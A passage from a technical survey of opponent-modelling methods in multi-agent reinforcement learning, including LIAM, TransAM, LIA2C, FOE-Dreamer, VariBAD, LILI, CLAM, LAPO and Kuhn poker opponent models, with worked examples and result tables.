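| CARL | None | The other agent's trajectory | Which two trajectories come from the same episode |
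| CBAM | None | The label of the other agent's policy | That label |
| VariBad | None | None | The controlled agent's own next observation and reward |
| NAM | None | None | Nothing |

FIAM, which has full access, is the upper reference point. The lower one is NAM, a recurrent policy that can use its memory to model the other agent implicitly. Each agent was trained five times from different random starting points, for 40 million steps in double speaker-listener and 10 million in the other games.

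In all three games, LIAM's returns were closer to FIAM's than to NAM's. CBAM came close to LIAM in double speaker-listener, where the message codes made the partners easy to tell apart, but it could not distinguish the policies in the other games. When Papoudakis and colleagues combined every message code with every navigation policy to make 100 partners, LIAM's lead over CBAM grew. They attribute CARL's lower returns to its easier task, which is to match the two agents' trajectories. For example, if both agents know where the modelled agent is, its position alone can be enough to match the trajectories, so the embedding can leave out everything else.

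These tests used the same ten policies as training, so they measure how well LIAM recognises and responds to familiar agents. In the comparison with TAO, LIAM also faced unfamiliar opponents, and its results there were mixed.

None of the agents receives rewards as input, although VariBad and the method on which NAM is modelled normally use them. Leaving them out makes double speaker-listener much harder. Suppose the partner is 0.8 from its landmark, and the controlled agent is 1.0 from the red landmark, 0.6 from the green and 1.4 from the blue. A reward of −0.9 means that the two agents' distances from their own landmarks add up to 1.8, so the controlled agent must be 1.0 from its landmark, which is therefore the red one. An agent that received the reward could in principle work out its colour after one step without modelling its partner. Rewards are often unavailable once a system is in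 use, which is a good reason to withhold them, but NAM and VariBad might have done much better with them.

In the other two games, the foraging partner and the predators see the whole environment, so reconstructing their observations means estimating the complete state, including things the controlled agent cannot see. Some of LIAM's advantage may therefore come from locating hidden food rather than from recognising its partner's policy.

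### What happens without each part

Papoudakis and colleagues also tested six altered versions of LIAM in double speaker-listener. Returns fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only actions or only observations. They also fell when the encoder received only the agent's observations or only its actions. The agent's actions include its messages, so an encoder that doesn't receive them has no record of the messages the partner is reacting to.

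LIAM-Local, the version that did worst, predicted the controlled agent's own next observation and current action. It is a closer comparison to LIAM than NAM is, because it also has an encoder, a decoder and an auxiliary task. Its result is therefore good evidence that the other agent's records help in training.

The result is weaker evidence that LIAM benefits from modelling its partner. The partner's observation includes the controlled agent's own colour, which LIAM-Local never receives, even as a training target. A useful control would train the encoder to predict only that colour. If this version matched LIAM, most of the gain in this game would have little to do with predicting the partner's behaviour.

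The sixth version replaced the encoder with a variational one, similar to MeLIBA's, that outputs a distribution over embeddings. It achieved lower returns than LIAM. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that the penalty for changing the distribution was too restrictive, but reducing its weight gave no important benefit over the simpler method.

### Working out one's own colour

One episode of double speaker-listener shows how the embedding develops. The controlled agent is red and its partner is blue. At step 0, the decoder's outputs for the controlled agent's three possible colours are all close to 0.3. By step 7, the highest output is for blue, and the agent is heading for the blue landmark. It keeps sending different messages and observing how its partner reacts. After about ten steps, the highest output is for red, and the agent turns towards the correct landmark.

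The partner's messages encode the agent's own colour, but partners use different codes, so the same message might mean red from one partner and blue from another. In the set of ten partners, each message code came with one navigation policy. A partner's movements in response to the agent's messages can therefore help to identify the partner, and with it the code needed to work out the agent's colour.

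The initial outputs near 0.3 are what squared error should produce. The colour is a vector with a 1 for the true colour and 0 for the other two. If a colour has probability $p$ and the decoder outputs $x$ for it, the expected error is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $x$ is $2x - 2p$, so the error is lowest at $x = p$. With three equally likely colours, the best output is one third for each, which gives a total expected error of 0.67. Guessing a single colour outright would give an error of 0 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.33 on average.

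Papoudakis and colleagues point out that the outputs are not a probability distribution, because they can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A perfectly trained decoder would still output the correct probabilities here, so values outside that range are a sign of imperfect training.

Across many episodes, LIAM identified both the partner's action and its own colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

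### What local data do not contain

At the 20th step, LIAM predicted actions less accurately in foraging and predator-prey than in double speaker-listener. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this to the controlled agent not always being able to see the other agents. The other agents' policies probably matter too, because some of the foraging partners act partly at random, while the partners in double speaker-listener repeat the same message throughout an episode.

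Full records in training cannot make up for information the controlled agent lacks when it acts, as in rock-paper-scissors with hidden moves and payoffs. If two situations give the agent the same history, the encoder gives them the same embedding, even if their full records differ. The best the decoder can then output is the average observation and the probability of each action, given that history.

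Suppose a modelled agent is visible in 60% of steps, and the network predicts its action perfectly whenever it is visible. In the other 40%, its five actions are equally likely and the local history contains no clue to them. The highest possible accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

The average action-reconstruction error cannot fall below $0.4 \ln 5 \approx 0.64$ either. A larger network or more training episodes would not change these limits.

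Real agents are usually more predictable than this. A partner that was walking towards food when it went out of view is probably still walking towards it. If the network could predict half of the unseen actions correctly, the limit would rise to 80%.

The limit also depends on what the controlled agent does. If the agent in the first example stayed close enough to see its partner in 80% of steps, the limit would rise from 68% to 84%. But a prey that gets better at avoiding predators may see them less often, so its prediction accuracy could fall as its return rises.

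Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, describe a small game in which an agent's success depends on information it can't observe. A ship must cross a 3-by-3 grid without meeting a pirate, and each can see only its own location. Walls block the direct route through the centre, so the ship must pass on the left or the right. Suppose the pirate waits on one of the two sides, each with probability 0.5. A ship that could see the pirate's location could always get past, but one that sees only its own gets past at most half the time, whichever encoder it uses.

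SLICR has an encoder and decoder like LIAM's, with an extra output that predicts the opponents' actions over the next several steps. Its optimality theorem assumes that the embedding preserves all the information about the opponents' strategies. In the ship's game, no embedding computed from the local history can do this.

On one map of a combat benchmark, SLICR won about 90% of games against unfamiliar opponents, while LIAM rarely won. But SLICR also takes its rewards from a formal description of the task and filters out training data from opponents that act at random, so the gap does not isolate the value of predicting future actions.

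Papoudakis and colleagues say that the other agent's actions must affect what the controlled agent observes. Otherwise, LIAM can learn only an average over the possible trajectories. They add that LIAM may work badly with images, because reconstruction gives every pixel equal weight even when most pixels are irrelevant.

Features that the agent cannot infer also make poor training targets. In *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*, Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025) learn a weight for each feature of the other agents' observations, so that features that are irrelevant or impossible to infer count for less. They also object to LIAM's practice of training the embedding separately from the policy.

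### Access in training and access in use

LIAM doesn't need the other agent's data after training, but training still requires that agent's observation and action at every step. Robots on the same team can log both. A human player's actions may be recorded, but the player's observations usually are not.

LIAM also learns how its own history relates to the behaviour of the partners it trained with. If a new partner used a familiar message for a different colour, the encoder could confidently infer the wrong colour.

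Three later methods also act without seeing other agents' records, but they differ in what they need for training. *TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) keeps LIAM's training targets but changes the encoder. *Latent Interactive A2C for Improved RL in Open Many-Agent Systems* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2023) trains each agent on its own noisy view of what the others do. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) applies the design to network defence and uses an attacker's actions as training labels.

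| | Data about others in training | Input in use |
|---|---|---|
| LIAM | Their observations and actions | The agent's own observations and actions |
| TransAM | Their observations and actions | The agent's own observations, actions and rewards |
| LIA2C | The agent's own noisy observations of their actions | The current public observation |
| FOE-Dreamer | The attacker's next action and target | The defender's own observations and actions |

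Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues make the same division as LIAM, with opponents' trajectories available only in training.

### A transformer that reads the agent's own history

A recurrent encoder has to compress all its past inputs into a memory that it updates at each step. TransAM instead uses a transformer, which can attend directly to any step within a fixed window. For each step, the transformer takes the agent's previous reward, previous action and current observation as separate inputs. The policy receives the transformer's output for the latest observation.

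Wallace and colleagues tested TransAM in predator-prey, foraging, a cooking game and cooperative navigation, in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. They trained each method five times for 10 million steps. In every game, TransAM scored at least as high as an agent with full access to the others' observations and actions, and LIAM performed similarly. The full-access agent's score is not a true upper limit, because that agent has more inputs to learn from and a limited training run may not make the best use of them.

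Accurate prediction did not reliably lead to high returns. One comparison method adapted TAO's encoder to read only the controlled agent's own trajectory. Wallace and colleagues report that it predicted actions at least as well as TransAM in three of the four games, yet earned the lowest returns in most of them. LIAM predicted actions less accurately than the other methods but earned much higher returns than the TAO adaptation.

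Three altered versions of TransAM, tested in cooperative navigation, show the same weak connection:

| Version | Return | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TransAM | −48.76 | 85.72% |
| Reward, action and observation combined into one input | −48.94 | 78.68% |
| Average of all outputs instead of the latest one | −49.37 | 61.67% |
| Decoder that predicts only actions | −49.93 | 72.08% |

Accuracy varies by 24 percentage points, but returns vary by only about 2%. The version that predicted only actions had the lowest return, although it was more accurate than the version that averaged its outputs. Reconstructing observations may therefore help in a way that action accuracy does not measure, but the differences in return are small, so this needs more evidence.

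Foraging was the game in which TransAM had the most trouble predicting its partner and outperforming the other methods. In the cooking game, its predictions improved fastest over an episode, and its return exceeded that of the other methods by the widest margin. Wallace and colleagues see this as a sign that better modelling leads to better play, but the four games differ in too many other ways to establish that.

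### Many agents and a noisy view of them

LIAM's decoder needs a separate set of outputs for each modelled agent, which becomes unwieldy with a hundred agents. He, Doshi and Banerjee's LIA2C predicts how many agents choose each action instead of each agent's individual action. With 99 other agents and three actions, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{47}$ possible joint actions but only 5,050 possible sets of counts. This simplification works if the rewards and the next state depend only on the counts.

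Their main test is a simulated business in which each employee chooses between helping itself, helping the group, or a balance of the two. If more employees help themselves than help the group, the firm's financial health declines. All employees see the volume of orders, which is a rough sign of that health, and each receives a private, partly unreliable report of the others' actions.

The encoder reads the public observation, the private report, the agent's own action and its previous estimate of how often the others choose each action. The decoder predicts the next public observation and an updated estimate. The loss has three terms:

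- The squared error in the predicted public observation.
- An error that is low when the new estimate fits the agent's private reports.
- A penalty for departing from a separate Bayesian calculation of the same estimate.

The Bayesian calculation adds up counts. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for each of the three actions, and a report on 29 colleagues gives counts of 15, 7 and 7. The totals become 16, 8 and 8, so the estimated frequencies are 50%, 25% and 25%. The full method also corrects for errors in the reports.

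Unlike in LIAM, only the critic receives the embedding. The policy acts on the public observation alone, and the designer discards the encoder, the decoder and the critic after training. One reason is that the encoder needs the agent's current action as input, so it cannot run before the policy has chosen that action. The model of the other agents can therefore improve learning, but it does not help the trained agent adapt to a particular group of other agents.

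In firms with 30 and 100 agents, LIA2C reached the optimal policy after about 2 million steps, compared with 3.5 million for an earlier version that kept the Bayesian calculation outside the network. LIAM converged to worse policies, which He, Doshi and Banerjee attribute to the noise in the private reports. LIA2C's results also varied 44% less than LIAM's.

Without the third term of its loss, LIA2C did not reach the optimal policy within 5 million steps, and its policies were about as good as LIAM's. Its advantage over LIAM therefore seems to come mainly from imitating the Bayesian calculation rather than from the encoder-decoder design.

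The researchers also let a manager hire and fire employees, so that the number of agents could change. LIA2C learned to hire eight employees, the best number under the game's rewards, after about 3.5 million steps. LIAM did not reach a good policy. In a battle between two teams of ten, LIA2C won about 80% of games after 2 million steps, when the other methods were all below 50%. LIAM eventually came close to LIA2C's win rate, but its results varied more.

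LIA2C can be trained and run without internal records from other agents, but it needs regular reports of their actions. The Bayesian calculation also requires the reliability of those reports as an input. A foraging agent would receive no such reports while its partner was behind a wall.

### Defending a computer network

A network defender often has to guess what an intruder is doing. In Du and Kiekintveld's test network of eight machines, the defender checks every five seconds for alerts, machines that are down and traps that have gone off, but it cannot see which machines the attacker controls. Simulated employees also use the network, and their ordinary activity can trigger the same alerts as an attack.

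The defender can isolate or restart a machine, monitor it more closely, set a decoy or wait. The right choice depends on which of two scripted attackers it faces. Avoidant leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while Enticed may carry on if the target looks valuable.

FOE-Dreamer's opponent encoder reads the defender's last ten observations and actions and produces a 64-number embedding. During training, two outputs predict the attacker's next action and the machine it will target. Unlike LIAM, FOE-Dreamer does not reconstruct the other agent's observations. The encoder never receives a label for the attacker's type, but its embeddings for the two types formed clearly separate groups.

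The rest of the system is a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment responds to the defender's actions. It has one component for the effects of those actions and another for ordinary user activity. The defender learns mostly from sequences of up to 30 steps simulated by the world model, and the encoder updates its embedding at each simulated step.

Imagined practice matters because real practice is slow. An episode of 100 steps takes about eight minutes. In three days, eight copies of the network can collect at most about 415,000 steps, while LIAM's experiments used 10 to 40 million.

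The table shows the average total reward per episode over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better. Rainbow and IQN are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that use neither a world model nor the attacker labels.

| Defender | Against Avoidant | Against Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Without a separate component for user activity | −62 | −48 |
| Without that component or the opponent model | −78 | −58 |
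| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| IQN | −118 | −84 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| No defence | −178 | −285 |

Against Avoidant, FOE-Dreamer outperforms Rainbow by 54 points. A plain world model accounts for 24 of these, the opponent model adds 16, and the separate component for user activity adds the remaining 14. Against Enticed, the corresponding gains are 18, 10 and 10.

Du and Kiekintveld suggest that the opponent model helps more against Avoidant because its probing and retreating leave the defender uncertain for longer. The evidence for this is limited, since the 16-point gain is the difference between two versions whose results had standard deviations of 12 and 16 points across the five runs. The researchers also did not test how much the opponent model contributes when the world model already has a separate component for user activity.

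The embedding can also take too long to settle. Against Avoidant, the defender sometimes alternated between isolating and restarting a machine while the embedding of the attacker was still changing, which disrupted users unnecessarily.

Both attackers appeared in training and testing, and neither learned from the defender's behaviour. FOE-Dreamer's training labels come from the test network, which runs the attacker's script and so has a record of every action the attacker takes. Defenders of a real network would have no such record of an intruder. They could use the trained encoder but would need another source of labels to keep training it on new attackers.

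## Learning without records of the other agent's actions

A network defender without a log of the intruder's actions still has records of its sensor readings, its own actions and what happened next. An agent can use such data to train an encoder to predict the agent's own future or to match observations from the same episode. It can also try to infer the other agent's actions from visible changes and use the inferred actions as labels.

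### Predicting one's own future

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, designed an encoder that identifies an unknown task while the agent is carrying it out. MeLIBA later reused most of the design, including an encoder that outputs a distribution over an embedding $m$. VariBAD's encoder reads only the agent's own states, actions and rewards, and its decoder predicts the states and rewards of the whole trajectory, including the part still to come. The objective has the same two terms as MeLIBA's, but the prediction term scores

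$$\sum_{i}\Big[\log p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a^1_i, m) + \log p(r_{i+1} \mid s_i, a^1_i, s_{i+1}, m)\Big].$$

The other agent's actions do not appear in it.

The original experiments had no other agents, but the method can treat an opponent as part of the task. Opponents with different policies change the controlled agent's states and rewards in different ways, so an embedding that distinguishes them improves the predictions. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the best prediction of the payoff from playing paper is 0.5 before round one, but 1 or 0 afterwards. Storing the opponent's type in the embedding therefore improves the predictions, even though nobody records the opponent's hand. Two opponents with the same effect on the controlled agent get the same embedding, which does no harm unless they start to behave differently later.

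In a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD searched the cells systematically and, from its third attempt, did as well as an agent given the goal's location. Posterior sampling, which heads for one guessed goal at a time, needed six attempts. On four simulated robot tasks, only VariBAD and a recurrent policy without a decoder adapted within the first episode. The recurrent policy did worse on one task and learned more slowly, so training a decoder to predict states and rewards seems to help, but a policy with memory can do much of the adapting without one.

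Evidence with opponents comes from Papoudakis and colleagues, whose version of VariBAD earned less than LIAM but did not receive its usual reward inputs.

### A partner that changes between meetings

VariBAD assumes that the hidden task stays the same. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, consider a partner that keeps one strategy $z^i$ during interaction $i$ and may then change it:

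$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i).$$

Here $\tau^i$ contains the controlled agent's own states, actions and rewards. The other agent's next strategy is assumed to depend only on its current strategy and the latest interaction. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some agents, such as those trained by reinforcement learning, may not have such predictable strategies. A deceptive opponent that builds up a false pattern over many games would not fit the assumption either.

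Their method, LILI, encodes one interaction and uses the embedding to predict the states and rewards of the next. Its input and target come from different episodes, as with Grover and colleagues' encoder, but here the order matters because the encoder must predict how the partner will change. The policy maximises reward across many interactions, so it can give up some reward now to steer the partner towards a more convenient strategy.

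In the first simulation, the agent tries to reach a target it cannot see. After each interaction, the target moves one step clockwise around a circle if the agent finished inside the circle, and one step anticlockwise otherwise. The agent's rewards depend on its distance from the target, so rewards collected at three points not on a line are enough to locate it. LILI learned to alternate between finishing inside and outside, which kept the target close to the agent's starting point. Its final average reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent that could see the target and −5.05 for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent.

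LILI's reward fell as the target's rule became more complicated. When the target's direction depended on the majority of the last five interactions, the reward fell to −1.74, although LILI's encoder received all five. With eleven interactions it fell to −4.49, close to the ordinary agent's −5.16. Noise affected LILI less. The reward fell only to −1.72 when the standard deviation of the target's step size was as large as the average step.

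The other simulations were a lunar lander with a landing pad that switched sides every time, and two driving tasks where another car moved into the lane the agent had last used. LILI performed almost as well as the agent with full information in all three. Steering the partner had no benefit in these tasks because all of the partner's strategies were equally good for the agent.

Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker aimed left, centre or right, always away from where the blocker had last ended up. The blocker could see its own position and how far away the puck was, but not which side the puck was heading for. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for the ordinary agent and 18% for random movement. Blocking on the left earned a bonus, and LILI got the striker to aim left 41% of the time. The maximum was 50%, because the striker never aimed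 the same way twice in a row.

Against a human expert, a version of LILI that did not try to influence its opponent blocked 29 of 40 shots, and the ordinary agent blocked 18. The full version was too brittle for this test because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a person's shot was slightly off. The human followed the robot striker's rule of aiming away from the last block. The experiments therefore show that LILI can learn the kind of rule it assumes opponents follow, but not how it would deal with people who change strategy for other reasons.

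### Matching pieces of the same episode

An agent can also learn an embedding without predicting anything about the future. Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CLAM, which trains a transformer on the controlled agent's observations alone. For each episode in a batch of $N$, the program cuts out two stretches at random and blanks some of the steps in one of them. The encoder turns the intact stretch into an embedding $c'_i$ and the other into $c''_i$. Training minimises

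$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(c'_i \cdot c''_i/\delta)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(c'_i \cdot c''_k/\delta)},$$

where the dot product measures similarity and $\delta$ is a temperature. The loss is low when each stretch resembles the other stretch from its own episode more than it resembles the rest. Suppose the batch has three episodes and the temperature is 1. If the similarity is 2 for the true match and 0 for the other two, the loss is 0.24. If all three are equal, it is 1.10.

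The modelled agent keeps the same policy throughout an episode, so information about that policy helps to match the two stretches. Anything else that stays the same, such as the layout of the food, also helps. Grover and colleagues reduced the influence of such features by comparing different episodes of the same agent, but CLAM has no labels identifying those episodes. With ten equally likely policies, about one in ten of the pairs treated as mismatches share a policy, and the loss pushes their embeddings apart too.

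Ma and colleagues tested CLAM in foraging, in predator-prey and on two maps of the combat game StarCraft, where one teammate followed an unhelpful policy. CLAM earned the highest average returns in all four settings, at least 28% more than an ordinary agent without a model of others. On the StarCraft maps, it won about three times as often as that agent. LIAM came second, although its training used the other agent's observations and actions.

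It is unclear how much of CLAM's lead over LIAM comes from contrastive learning, because CLAM also uses a transformer instead of LIAM's recurrent encoder. Training the same transformer on LIAM's targets, as Wallace and colleagues did in TransAM, would allow a fairer comparison. The agents also met the same ten policies in training and testing.

Ma and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a separate network to predict the predators' actions from the encoder's embedding and the current observation. They needed action labels only for this test. The network's accuracy rose from about 20% at the start of an episode to about 50% by step 10 and over 70% after step 30, while a network that received only the current observation stayed below 50%. The embedding clearly contains useful information about the predators, though some of the difference must come simply from having a memory of earlier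 steps.

### Working out actions from their effects

If the controlled agent can see another agent move, it may be able to infer the missing actions. An inverse dynamics model estimates $P(a \mid s, s')$, the probability of each action given the states before and after it. Ledezma and colleagues' robot soccer system and the MADDPG variant with action inference both used such models with other agents present, but both learned the models from recordings that included the actions.

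Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, removed the need for those recordings. Their agent learns in three steps:

1. It acts at random and trains an inverse model on its own actions and their effects.
2. It watches a demonstrator and labels each change of state with the action that the model considers most likely.
3. It learns to imitate the demonstrator from the labelled states.

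In four simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a four-legged robot run, the resulting policies performed about as well as those from methods that received the demonstrator's true actions. They balanced the pole perfectly but were worse than the alternatives at driving a car up a hill.

These were tests of imitation with a single agent. In opponent modelling, the inferred actions could serve as training labels for a method like LIAM. The other agent's actions would have to work like the controlled agent's own, a weaker requirement than SOM's assumption that the two agents choose similar actions. The controlled agent would also have to see enough of the other agent to notice what had changed.

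### The agent beside the wall

As on the foraging grid, walking into a wall leaves no visible trace. If an agent with a wall to its east does not move, it may have waited or tried to go east, and only its policy can separate the two:

$$P(\text{wait} \mid \text{no movement}) = \frac{\pi(\text{wait} \mid s)}{\pi(\text{wait} \mid s) + \pi(\text{east} \mid s)}.$$

| | Chance of waiting | Chance of walking east | Probability that it waited, if it did not move |
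|---|---|---|---|
| Random explorer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Guard | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Agent looking for a way through | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.1 |

An inverse model trained on random exploration will output 0.5 for all three. Torabi and colleagues' method must then pick one action as the label, and it may pick the same one every time. It can repeat the process with data from the new imitation policy, but this could entrench the mistake. If the first labels were "wait", the imitator will wait beside walls, and training on its data will make the inverse model rate waiting as even more likely.

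The mistake does not affect predictions of the agent's next position while the wall stays in place. But if a door opens, the guard will stay and the other agent will walk through. Earlier movements may help tell them apart, since an agent that has just walked along the wall trying every gap is probably not a guard.

Assuming that the other agent is rational can also help. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) studies the reverse problem, where the learner knows an agent's actions and the messages it received but not its position or goal. A rational agent would not move into the edge of the grid, because that wastes a step. If such an agent on a 4-by-4 grid moves right twice and then up, it must have started in one of the two left-hand columns, below the top row. The network used this kind of reasoning to decode messages about 25 possible goals. It got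 12 right and was one step off for another 12. The test was favourable because the demonstrations came from the same policy that the network used to interpret them.

### Latent actions

The inverse model above still needs to know what the possible actions are. LAPO, from Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, learns its own codes for them from video. An inverse model sees the observations before and after a change and outputs a code $z_t$, called a latent action. A forward model receives the earlier observations and the code, and must predict what comes next:

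$$z_t = f_{\text{inv}}(o_{t-k:t}, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = f_{\text{fwd}}(o_{t-k:t}, z_t).$$

If the code could hold a whole image, the inverse model could copy the next observation into it. LAPO therefore limits the code to combinations of a small set of learned vectors. The shortest description of the change between observations is then often the action that caused it.

Schmidt and Jiang trained LAPO on expert play in 16 video games and found that the codes often formed groups matching the true actions. A policy that imitated the codes needed only about 200 labelled steps to translate them into real actions, after which it outperformed an ordinary agent trained for 4 million steps. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) had earlier described a method that learns a policy over latent actions directly, then matches those actions to real ones.

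Robotics researchers now use latent actions to train robots on video. The survey *From Video to Control* (2026) describes a method called LAPA, which trains a robot's policy to predict latent actions and then fine-tunes it on a fairly small set of labelled robot actions. According to *LAFP* (2026), several studies have found that labelling about 10% of the actions significantly improves imitation. *LAFP* also describes attempts to keep irrelevant movement out of the latent actions, for example by using language instructions or the robot's skeleton.

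These results are about imitation and control. An opponent model might not need to translate the codes into real actions, because its decoder could predict the codes instead. But irrelevant movement would be a bigger problem with several agents. LAPO's code has to account for everything in the next image that the earlier images do not determine. Two agents with five moves each can produce 25 combinations, and four agents 625. One code for the whole image would not show which agent did what. Giving both models the controlled agent's own action would remove one source of variation, and a system that tracked each agent could learn separate codes.

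*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) proves that a version of LAPO's objective recovers the true actions, up to relabelling, under certain conditions. One condition is that different actions always have different effects, which fails beside a wall, where moving into the wall has the same effect as staying still. Lachapelle also shows that the code may contain no information when the policy is deterministic. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, the forward model can predict the next state without the code. Recordings of several agents with different policies would help, because the state alone would no longer determine the action.

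| | Data used to learn the model | Original tests |
|---|---|---|
| VariBAD | The agent's own states, actions and rewards | Single-agent tasks |
| LILI | The same, from consecutive interactions | Partners that follow set rules |
| CLAM | The agent's own observations | Opponents and teammates with familiar policies |
| Behavioural cloning from observation | The agent's own actions and their effects, and a demonstrator's states | Single-agent imitation |
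| LAPO | Video of expert play | Imitation in video games |

### Visible bets and hidden cards

In poker, every action is visible, but an opponent's cards may stay hidden. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) explains why counting actions is not enough in that case. The test game is Kuhn poker, which uses only a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in a dollar and gets one card, and there is at most one further bet of a dollar. If a player folds, neither sees the other's card.

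Suppose the agent holds the queen and bets in 100 hands. The opponent has the king in 50 of them and always calls. It has the jack in the other 50 and calls 20% of the time. The agent sees 50 calls with a king, 10 calls with a jack and 40 folds with an unknown card.

| Way of estimating | Calls with a king | Calls with a jack |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the hands where the card was shown | 100% | 100% |
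| Split the folds evenly between the two cards | 71% | 33% |
| Find the rates that best explain all 100 hands | 100% | 20% |

The first method estimates that the opponent never folds, although the opponent folded 40 times. The third method works because it treats each fold as possible with either card, with a total probability of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c_K) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c_J)$, where $c_K$ and $c_J$ are the calling rates.

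Ganzfried's method does this for whole games. An observability function $o(\ell_t)$ lists every course of play that fits what the agent saw in hand $t$. The method then chooses the opponent strategy $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_r (\alpha_r - 1)\log y_r + \sum_t \log\Big(\sum_{r \in o(\ell_t)} q_r\, y_r\Big).$$

Here $y_r$ is the probability that the opponent makes the choices in sequence $r$, and $q_r$ accounts for the probabilities of the cards. The first sum is a prior, which matters less as more hands are played. When every $\alpha_r$ is at least 1, every local maximum is also a global maximum, so standard methods can solve the problem efficiently.

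The same idea could help with the agent beside the wall. When the agent does not move, the training loss could be $-\log(q_{\text{wait}} + q_{\text{east}})$, which does not require choosing between the two labels.

Earlier poker methods applied type-based reasoning to a fixed sample of strategies. Ganzfried shows that such a model may never match the opponent's actual strategy. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 80% of the time and no strategy in the sample plays it more than half the time, no mixture of those strategies can give rock a probability above 50%.

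Ganzfried compared the methods over 3,000 hands of Kuhn poker against each of 100 random opponents. By the end, the new method was earning an average of 0.573 per hand, almost as much as the 0.576 available to a player who knew the opponent's strategy. Three methods that used samples of ten strategies earned between 0.537 and 0.557. The best equilibrium strategy for each opponent, which does not use past hands, averaged 0.173.

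The method is also consistent, meaning that its model will converge to the opponent's true strategy as the number of hands grows, provided that strategy stays fixed. The agent must also have a set of strategies whose results, taken together, could come from only one opponent strategy, and it must keep using each of them in a share of hands that doesn't shrink to zero. Always playing the best response to the current model may not satisfy this condition. For example, an agent that always bets will never find out what its opponent does after a check.

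## Choosing what to predict about the other agent

If betting is an agent's best choice whatever its opponent would do after a check, predicting that response cannot raise the agent's winnings. Most of the networks described so far still have a fixed prediction target, usually the other agent's next action. Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*, call predicting the next action shortsighted and predict a future state instead. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that no single target suits every task, and let the agent learn which predictions to use.

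### Rock-paper-scissors and chess

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compare two games. In rock-paper-scissors, knowing the opponent's next action is enough to choose the winning response. Predicting future states adds little, since nothing carries over to the next round. In chess, knowing the next move is useful, but strong play depends on how the position develops over many moves.

Yu and colleagues give an example of how actions can obscure a simple plan. An opponent walks from (0, 0) to (2, 2) by moving up twice and right twice, in any of six orders. If all six are equally likely, even a perfect model has a total action-reconstruction error of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ over the four moves, although the destination is certain. An agent racing the opponent to food at (2, 2) needs to predict only the destination, but an agent trying to intercept it at (0, 1) needs to predict its next move.

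| Target | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Enough when the next reward depends on it | Many routes can lead to the same result |
| Current observation | Helps to locate hidden cards, food or agents | Does not show what the other agent will do |
| Future state | Shows where play is heading | Includes irrelevant detail, and depends on the controlled agent's own moves |
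| Policy identity | Points to a reply that worked before | Needs labels, and no label fits a new opponent |
| Controlled agent's future rewards | Leaves out whatever does not affect the agent | Depends on how the agent currently plays |

### Two kinds of rock

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors can play rock with either hand, for the same payoffs. Action reconstruction penalises a network that cannot predict which hand the opponent will use, even when knowing this is useless. If the hand is random, the error in each round of rock cannot fall below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the hand is predictable, the embedding may use capacity to encode it. A network that predicts the agent's payoffs does not need to represent the hand unless the hand helps predict later play, as it would if left-handed rock usually came before paper.

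Pynadath and Marsella's *Minimal Mental Models* (2007) turned this idea into a general rule. An agent can merge two models of another agent if acting on one when the other is true does not lower its expected utility. In the paper's example, a simulated school bully has to predict a teacher's punishments. The bully starts with 66 possible teachers, who care about the students to different degrees. Merging the teachers who would behave identically leaves four or five for any one type of bully. The bully can also merge teachers who behave differently but leave it equally well off.

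Kuhn poker has a similar structure. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) describes the second player's sensible strategies by two probabilities, that of betting with a jack after a check and that of calling a bet with a queen. The infinitely many such strategies fall into six regions, each with one best reply, so the first player can choose that reply from the region alone.

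Yet the region may not be the easiest thing to learn. Hoehn and colleagues compared two agents. One estimated the two probabilities, and the other used a bandit algorithm to choose among the six replies and an equilibrium strategy. Against a typical opponent, the estimating agent came close to the best possible payoff rate after about 200 hands, while the bandit agent had still not done so after 900. The bandit agent learned from noisy winnings, whereas the estimating agent could learn from the opponent's individual choices. Predicting more detail than the final decision needs can therefore speed up learning.

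### OMG: a future state as a subgoal

Yu and colleagues' method, OMG, represents an opponent's subgoal as the embedding of a state that occurs within the next $H$ steps. It needs no explicit list of goals. Training works as follows:

1. A variational autoencoder learns to embed states from games with the training opponents. Its parameters then stay fixed.
2. The agent plays, and a selector looks back at the $H$ states that followed each step $t$ and picks one of them, $s^g_t$.
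3. An inference network learns to produce an embedding close to that of $s^g_t$ from the history up to step $t$.
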